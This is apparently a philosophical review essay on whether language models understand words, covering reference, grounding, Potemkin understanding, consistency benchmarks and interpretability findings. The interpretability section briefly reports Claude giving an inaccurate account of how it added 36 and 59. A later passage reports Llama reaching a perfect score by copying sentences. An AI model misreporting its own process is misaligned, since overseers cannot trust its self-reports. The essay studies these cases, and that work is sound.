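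Floridi and colleagues also compare a model to Poe's raven, which repeats "Nevermore", but with better statistics. The comparison doesn't explain how a model can produce a correct proof that nobody has written before. Borrowing also doesn't distinguish models from people as sharply as they suggest, since nearly everyone borrows the reference of "uranium" from other speakers. People differ from models in having some words whose reference they didn't borrow, and it is an open question how many of those a speaker needs.

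Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops the point about responsibility into a general account of conversations with models. In this account, only people enforce what counts as correct, only people are accountable, and a model's output has whatever standing people give it. Fenoglio says no behaviour could show that a model had crossed the line between models and people, because that line depends on the model's position in a practice, not its abilities.

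Floridi and colleagues mention a case that fits this well. An Air Canada chatbot told a customer about a refund policy for bereaved travellers that the airline didn't have, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline, not the chatbot, liable. But the complaint made sense only because the chatbot's answer was about refunds and was false. The words had a definite meaning for everyone involved, whoever was responsible for them. Being accountable for words also seems different from understanding them. A three-year-old isn't accountable for much of what she says, and a prisoner whose word counts for nothing still understands the letters he reads. The account therefore can't be used to answer the question of understanding, which Fenoglio deliberately treats as secondary.

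### Referring to elms

Even if externalists are right and a model's word "elm" refers to elms, that may not help much in deciding whether the model understands the word. In an example of Putnam's, a man who can't tell elms from beeches points to an elm and says "This is a beech." We think he is mistaken, so his word "beech" refers to beeches, although he couldn't pick one out and leaves that to people who know about trees. A speaker can therefore refer to something with very little referential competence, and Luke shows that a speaker can refer to a person while having almost nothing right about them.

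The word "kettle" refers to kettles in the electronic dictionary, just as it does when the woman in her kitchen uses it, so reference doesn't distinguish her from the dictionary. The man with the beeches understands "beech" a little, because he knows that beeches are trees and that trees have leaves. He would understand it better if he could recognize a beech.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to picturing reference as a hook that joins one word to one thing. We never see such a link in other people, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept a correction, explain how the city relates to other things, and return to it later in the conversation. Rhee calls this pattern a referential profile. People build theirs partly from memory and perception. A model has at most a derivative profile, which training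 extracted from how people write and stored in the model's parameters.

This does not easily explain reference, because Luke refers to Peano with hardly any profile. It better describes what Luke lacks. Someone who could discuss Peano's work, correct mistakes about his life and distinguish him from Gödel would understand the name much better than Luke does, but would still refer to the same man. Fluent conversation can show most of a profile, so it is better evidence of this kind of understanding than of any ability to recognize things.

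The man with the beeches relies on experts for some of his words, but a text-only model would have to rely on other people for all of its words for physical things. Mandelkern and Linzen try to show that this needn't stop its words from referring. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to agree that Izzy can refer to Peano.

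Many people would probably agree, but Izzy differs from a language model in ways that may explain their judgment. He has a human brain, and when he asks to get out, we assume that he wants to. He may know what it is like to be hungry or afraid. If these assumptions are why we think he means what he writes, the example doesn't apply to a model. It is also far from obvious that a real child could learn any language this way.

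### Cameras, tools and robot arms

Many current models are trained on more than text, so the arguments about text-only systems don't apply to them without changes. Bender and Koller had already limited their argument to systems trained purely to predict strings. They thought that a learner with pictures, or with signs of whether a conversation had succeeded, might learn some aspects of meaning. A model trained on pictures with captions can count the jumping dogs in a photograph, so it has some of the referential competence that the octopus lacked.

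Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless deny that pictures are enough for referential grounding. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does over a lifetime. Engineers collect recordings from millions of people and train a model to predict the next few seconds from what came before. This model would connect the word "ball" with the look of a ball, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg. But it would never have kicked anything, and it would depend on other people's contact with the world just as a text-only model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that the recordings seem closer to the world than text does, but they attribute this to the recordings containing more information.

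Their blog post says that the most interesting systems are now those whose training connects seeing, acting and succeeding. Its examples are Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's models, which learn from images, language, the positions of a robot's joints and records of its movements. Training preserves some of such a model's internal states because they help the robot change the world in the intended way. If its state for "cup" is wrong, the robot's hand misses the cup, whatever any rater believes about cups. Attaching a finished language model to a robot that another program controls would achieve much less.

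Floridi and colleagues remain unconvinced, arguing that a photograph is one more representation that people have made, and that a robot processes data from its sensors without the rich experience that people have. But human brains also receive signals from sense organs and not the things themselves, as Rapaport stressed. If the difference is that people *experience* what they see, the requirement is consciousness, which many philosophers distinguish from understanding a language. Floridi and colleagues say a partial solution would look like a robot's contact with a limited part of the world, but argue that existing robots fall short. They accept that it is contentious whether some future robot could succeed.

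They treat tools in the same way, as sources of further text. That is reasonable when a model searches the web and finds an encyclopedia article. It is less convincing when the model queries a weather station and receives "4 °C". People built the thermometer and chose the scale, but nobody wrote the reading. It depends on the outside temperature at that moment, and the model's answer changes with it. Similarly, the woman's answer about her kettle depended on where the kettle was.

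This contact with the weather may not belong to the language model alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the states that are about things belong to the model, to one of its tools, or to the whole system as it works through a task. Searle's critics raised a similar question about the man and his room. But a system with a thermometer or an arm does more than map a language to itself, so if it understands "cold" or "cup", that doesn't show that such a mapping is enough for understanding.

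A model trained with cameras and robot arms can still hold a conversation purely in text, and a model trained only on text might in principle give exactly the same replies. Someone who thinks that only the model trained with cameras understands "cup" must therefore agree with Block that the replies alone don't show whether a model understands the word.

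## Experiments that look past fluent answers

No question could distinguish two systems that always gave the same replies, but real systems rarely match that closely. A model can answer one question as well as an expert, then answer a closely related one in a way that suggests it didn't understand the first.

### Defining a word and misusing it

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o could explain that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it needed a rhyme for "out" and chose "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

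Their argument is about exams. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject, and they think this is enough for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string in *X* a 1 if it counts as correct and a 0 if it doesn't. Let *f*\* be the right interpretation, and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which

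if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose pupils who misunderstand haikus always make one of two mistakes. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5, and the rest think any three-line poem is a haiku. Their teacher can then test them by asking whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku, because only the pupils who understand haikus will say no. A language model that doesn't understand haikus might also say no, because it rejects every poem that mentions a tractor. If models can go wrong in ways that people don't, a test that works for people may not work for models. Chen and colleagues made a similar point about the bar exam.

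Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the key sign of understanding, and the models gave one 94.2 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing examples that met certain conditions, and changing examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing.

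The Potemkin rate is the proportion of these later answers that were wrong. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no judgments right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for those, which makes a Potemkin rate of 1 equivalent to guessing. Their overall rate of 0.55 for judging examples therefore means that about 28 per cent of the judgments were wrong. A critical essay, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that doubling inflates the numbers, but it then halves the rates for producing and changing examples as well, which the researchers had not doubled. Here are some of the results as plain percentages of wrong answers:

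| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Changing examples | Disagreeing with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 29 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 | 2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 | 7 |
| All models | 28 | 40 | 40 | 11 |

The last column comes from a separate test, which included two more models. A model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged which it was without seeing the earlier request. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted the requests about a third of the time, so it can't simply have had a mistaken but stable idea of each concept. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, hardly ever contradicted itself, yet it got half of the changes wrong. Perhaps it produced easy examples when it could choose them.

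In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. The answer and the mark conflicted about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues count every conflict as a misunderstanding, because either the answer or the mark must be wrong. But one model wrote a question about how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" and then marked this wrong. Many people who know what a cousin is would have to work this out on paper, so the wrong mark may not show that the model misunderstood the concept.

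### People who know the rule

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would combine answers as GPT-4o did about the rhyme, but they didn't measure how often people misuse concepts they can define. The critical essay points out that students memorize definitions for exams without being able to apply them. The correctness of some answers was also debatable. For the psychological biases, the models classified 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists decided which answers were right.

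People can misapply a rule they understand. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people who can explain how to tell even numbers from odd ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. If stating the rule is a keystone, these people have Potemkin understanding of even numbers. It is more natural to say that they know what an even number is and made a mistake because 7 and 9 are odd.

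Studdiford and Lupyan also gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about everyday events. One reads "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", and the choices are "warmer" and "colder". People chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Many of the weaker models made the same mistakes as people. In a follow-up, 79 per cent of people realized that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent realized that stew would.

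These mistakes weren't just lapses of attention, because a second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when the same question came up again. Some may have come from reading the story charitably, since a listener who hears about a stove and a stew naturally assumes that the stove was mentioned for a reason. Still, nobody concludes from the answers that people don't understand "stew" or "table". A critic who draws that conclusion about a model has to show that its mistakes are of a different kind. Rhyming "out" with "soft" may be such a mistake, since few people who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme would do it.

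### Do newer models still do this?

Nobody seems to have repeated the definition test on the newest models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, come closest, with tests of whether a model agrees with itself. They tested ten models on 491 concepts, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all of them older than the strongest models of late 2026. A model first produced something with a certain property and then judged whether it had that property. If *A* is the rate of agreement and *p* the rate that guessing would give, the score is

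(*A* − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

When a model had to give an example of a concept and then judge whether it was valid, the average score was 0.89. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86, meaning it rejected about 7 per cent of its own examples if guessing would be right half the time. That is lower than GPT-4o's 32 per cent in 2025, but the newer concepts and questions may just have been easier, since GPT-4o also did very well on several of the new tests.

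GPT-5.2 did much worse when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the new question. It scored 0.13, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing. But the test doesn't show whether the rewriting or the answering went wrong. If the model left a correct option in the question, it was right to choose that option.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, a doctor with a firm but mistaken idea of which patients need urgent care would be consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often the models repeated mistakes that doctors had identified in AI-written medical answers. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for general medical knowledge. But the pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and within a single model,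 consistency didn't predict which concepts would lead to mistakes.

Other work also finds uneven performance. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can detect when someone uses a technical term in the wrong context, but they judge definitions unreliably and reject some correct ones. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles with three worked examples of a rule and ten new cases to apply it to. Models often got some of the ten right and others wrong. This inconsistency is a weakness, but requiring ten correct answers is a strict standard. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right on only about 60 per cent of the puzzles.

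### Matching people's ratings of words

A text-only model could use "kettle" consistently and still have a very different idea of kettles from someone who has burned her hand on one. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains why it matters to compare how models with and without access to the senses represent words. If both represented words in the same way, there would be little reason to think that grounding made a difference. If they differed, researchers could check which was more like people.

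In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people. Participants rated, for example, how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning was, how strongly they experienced it through each sense, and how much it involved parts of the body such as the hands or feet. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, according to the lead researcher's university (PolyU, 2025).

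The models resembled people most on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and very little on motor ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the models learned from what people bother to write down. Writers often mention that funerals are sad but rarely that people lift kettles with their hands. Models that had also been trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

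Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what the senses contribute. The separation isn't clean, because commercial models trained with and without images also differ in other ways, such as size. But a general improvement in the models wouldn't by itself explain a gain specifically in visual features. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that partial access to the senses may be enough for human-like concepts, which fits what we know about Helen Keller.

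A later result weakens the conclusion that text lacks the relevant information. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' ratings. The training supplied numbers rather than sights or sensations, so the models may have already learned a good deal about what people see and touch, but not how people express it on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-3 similarly needed a few examples before it could connect colour words with numerical codes.

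It is also odd to ask a system without a body how strongly it experiences a kettle through touch. The truthful answer would be "not at all", so the models were predicting what people would say. A woman born blind might give "kettle" a low rating for sight, but we wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand the word.

### What comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) used a freer task with more recent models. The researchers asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. They sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. They then checked whether people and models used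 each category for the same nouns.

The best model's answers correlated with people's at only 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 reached 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned feelings less often. Their answers also resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's, and larger models weren't reliably closer to people.

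The researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The gap looks wide against that figure, but the figure compares group averages, and any two individuals would surely agree much less. Other explanations for the gap are less promising. The results hardly changed when people, rather than a model, sorted the answers, and neither different instructions nor training on images closed the gap.

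When the researchers instead asked models to rate nouns directly on features such as colour or emotion, the best models came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling. So the models had much of the information but didn't use it spontaneously as people do. This is a difference in what comes to mind, and people can differ this way without misunderstanding one another. A judge may think of statutes when she hears "justice", while her nephew thinks of a referee who cheated his team.

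### Features that several languages share

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They found patterns, which researchers call features, that corresponded to categories such as the senses or social life. When they strengthened one of these features, the model listed more properties from that category. A feature is usually spread over many of the network's units, and a single unit is often part of several features.

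In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Many features were active in all three languages, including those for smallness and for opposites. Other features, specific to each language, helped determine which word the model produced. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.

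This counts against the idea that the model only continues each language with words that often occur together in it. If it did, there would be no reason to expect a change to its handling of opposites in English to work in Chinese. This is also stronger evidence than the similarity between different models' vectors, because changing the shared representation changed the answers.

However, the shared features don't show what "small" is about. They resemble the inner symbols that Fodor thinks people translate what they hear into, and Lewis's objection to Markerese also applies to them. A feature for smallness that connected only to other features and words would be one more symbol. Someone who thinks such a feature represents small things needs a further argument, such as Coelho Mollo and Millière's appeal to what training selected it for.

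### Changing a state and watching the answer

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B, a small model, as it processed true and false statements. Using activity from one layer, the classifier distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy. But a kitchen thermometer also contains information about whether the oven is on, and the oven doesn't use it. To find out whether an internal state affects what the model does, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

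*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses a medical example from Anthropic's work. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt describing a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, but a feature for it was active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model's first choice became "decreased appetite", a sign of gallbladder and bile duct problems, its other hypothesis.

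The model seems to have connected the symptoms in the prompt to "visual disturbances" through the disease, as a doctor would. It would not have needed a feature for preeclampsia if it had merely associated the words. Similarly, when it had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". The model also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the route through Texas.

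Keller and Eisenmann use results like these against the argument that a model trained only to predict the next word can't do anything sophisticated. They compare training to evolution, which favours whatever survives and reproduces, yet has produced animals that defend territories and form friendships. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to complicated processes, but we have to examine a particular model to find out whether it did so there.

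Such examinations are limited because researchers label and group many of the features by hand, the diagrams only approximate what the network does, and the method works for only some prompts. But the model's own account of what it did cannot replace them. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, one process estimated a sum of about 92 and another worked out that the last digit was 5, which together gave 95. Asked how it had done this, Claude instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying.

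Llama-3.1-8B uses a more orderly procedure. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, gets 14, and converts this to February. It uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours of the day. A system that had memorized separate answers about months and weekdays would not be expected to use the same units for both.

### An accurate map and a lost taxi

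Early work on internal representations used board games. Kenneth Li and colleagues, for example, could read the positions of the pieces from their Othello model's internal activity, and the model's moves changed when they altered that activity. Later researchers studied subjects less orderly than board games.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it produced legal turns almost every time. But its directions implied some streets that could not exist, such as streets that jumped over others. It also did badly when the researchers repeatedly forced it to detour. In 2024 they concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true street map.

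Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague examined the model's internal activity and found an accurate map. But on long journeys and detours, the model tracked its position too weakly, so it sometimes acted as if it were at the wrong intersection. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model was unreliable, but wrong that it lacked an accurate map.

Queloz and Beckmann think Potemkin failures may be similar. On their view, a model contains many processes of uneven quality, and a good one may stay inactive, receive the wrong input, lose out to a worse one, or need more steps than the model has time for. On a task with brackets, researchers raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent by strengthening reliable processes it already had. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognize its mistake, so Queloz and Beckmann see partial understanding rather than a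 façade.

This is a plausible reading, but nobody has shown that it is true of GPT-4o's poem. If we could explain every failure as a good process losing out to a bad one, no failure would count against understanding. The explanation needs evidence from inside the model, as in the taxi case. There is some for rhyme in general, since Keller and Eisenmann report that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies possible rhymes before it starts to write a line. But GPT-4o is a different model, so this finding doesn't establish what happened when it wrote the poem.

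A model can also fail a test because it lacks knowledge that the test isn't meant to measure. In one test of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes the label. GPT-3.5 passed this test but often failed when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that models made far fewer mistakes on such tests if the prompt spelled out what followed from the change, for example that the person could see the popcorn. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what a transparent bag lets someone see, rather than in keeping track of beliefs. Similarly, a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to retrieve "B is A". *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models reverse such facts easily when the prompt contains them, so the difficulty lies in how training stores facts.

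Correct answers need the same scrutiny. Queloz and Beckmann describe a model that learned to reliably sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It relied partly on the actors' names, and replacing a name often reversed its verdict. A case in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) is an even bigger problem for judging models by their scores. The task required sentences that matched in pairs from the outside in, like the letters of a palindrome. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out the structure, drafted and counted, but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B copied its first three sentences in reverse order and scored a perfect 1.

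### Proofs that nobody had written

Llama's trick worked because copying was enough for that task, but some tasks offer nothing to copy. Keller and Eisenmann mention that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those systems can't have memorized the proofs, because none existed yet.

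This rules out stored answers more firmly than any conversation could. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, explains that training doesn't give a model a table of finished replies, and these proofs illustrate the point. A system also couldn't have found them by checking every string of symbols, because there are far too many strings, as there were for Block's table. Even if a system made many attempts and a program rejected the bad ones, something had to guide it towards the few worth trying.

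A long proof also tests whether a system can use a concept rather than only define it. A student can recite the definition of a prime number and then misapply it. But a proof about primes may use the concept dozens of times, in combinations that no textbook contains, and one misuse can invalidate the proof. A system that regularly produces such proofs has excellent inferential competence with the concepts in them. Saying that it only imitates mathematicians would not explain why the imitation succeeds.

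It is less clear what this implies about the system's other abilities. We would expect a person who had solved a famous problem to do well on an ordinary exam in the same subject, because in people these abilities go together. Mancoridis and colleagues' argument about exams is a reason not to assume that they also go together in a model. Lin also distinguishes competence at a task from agency. A proof is evidence only of competence, and doesn't show that the system wanted to solve the problem or believes the theorem.

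Mathematics is also the subject in which reference to physical things matters least. Rapaport's student could derive new lines correctly without knowing what *p* and *q* stood for, and a program can check proofs with even less knowledge. People can't point to the number seven either, so a text-only model is at less of a disadvantage with "seven" than with "kettle". But people also use numbers to count kettles, and proving a theorem doesn't test whether a model can do that. A text-only model might prove a deep theorem about knots and still be unable to tell which of two ropes on a table is knotted.
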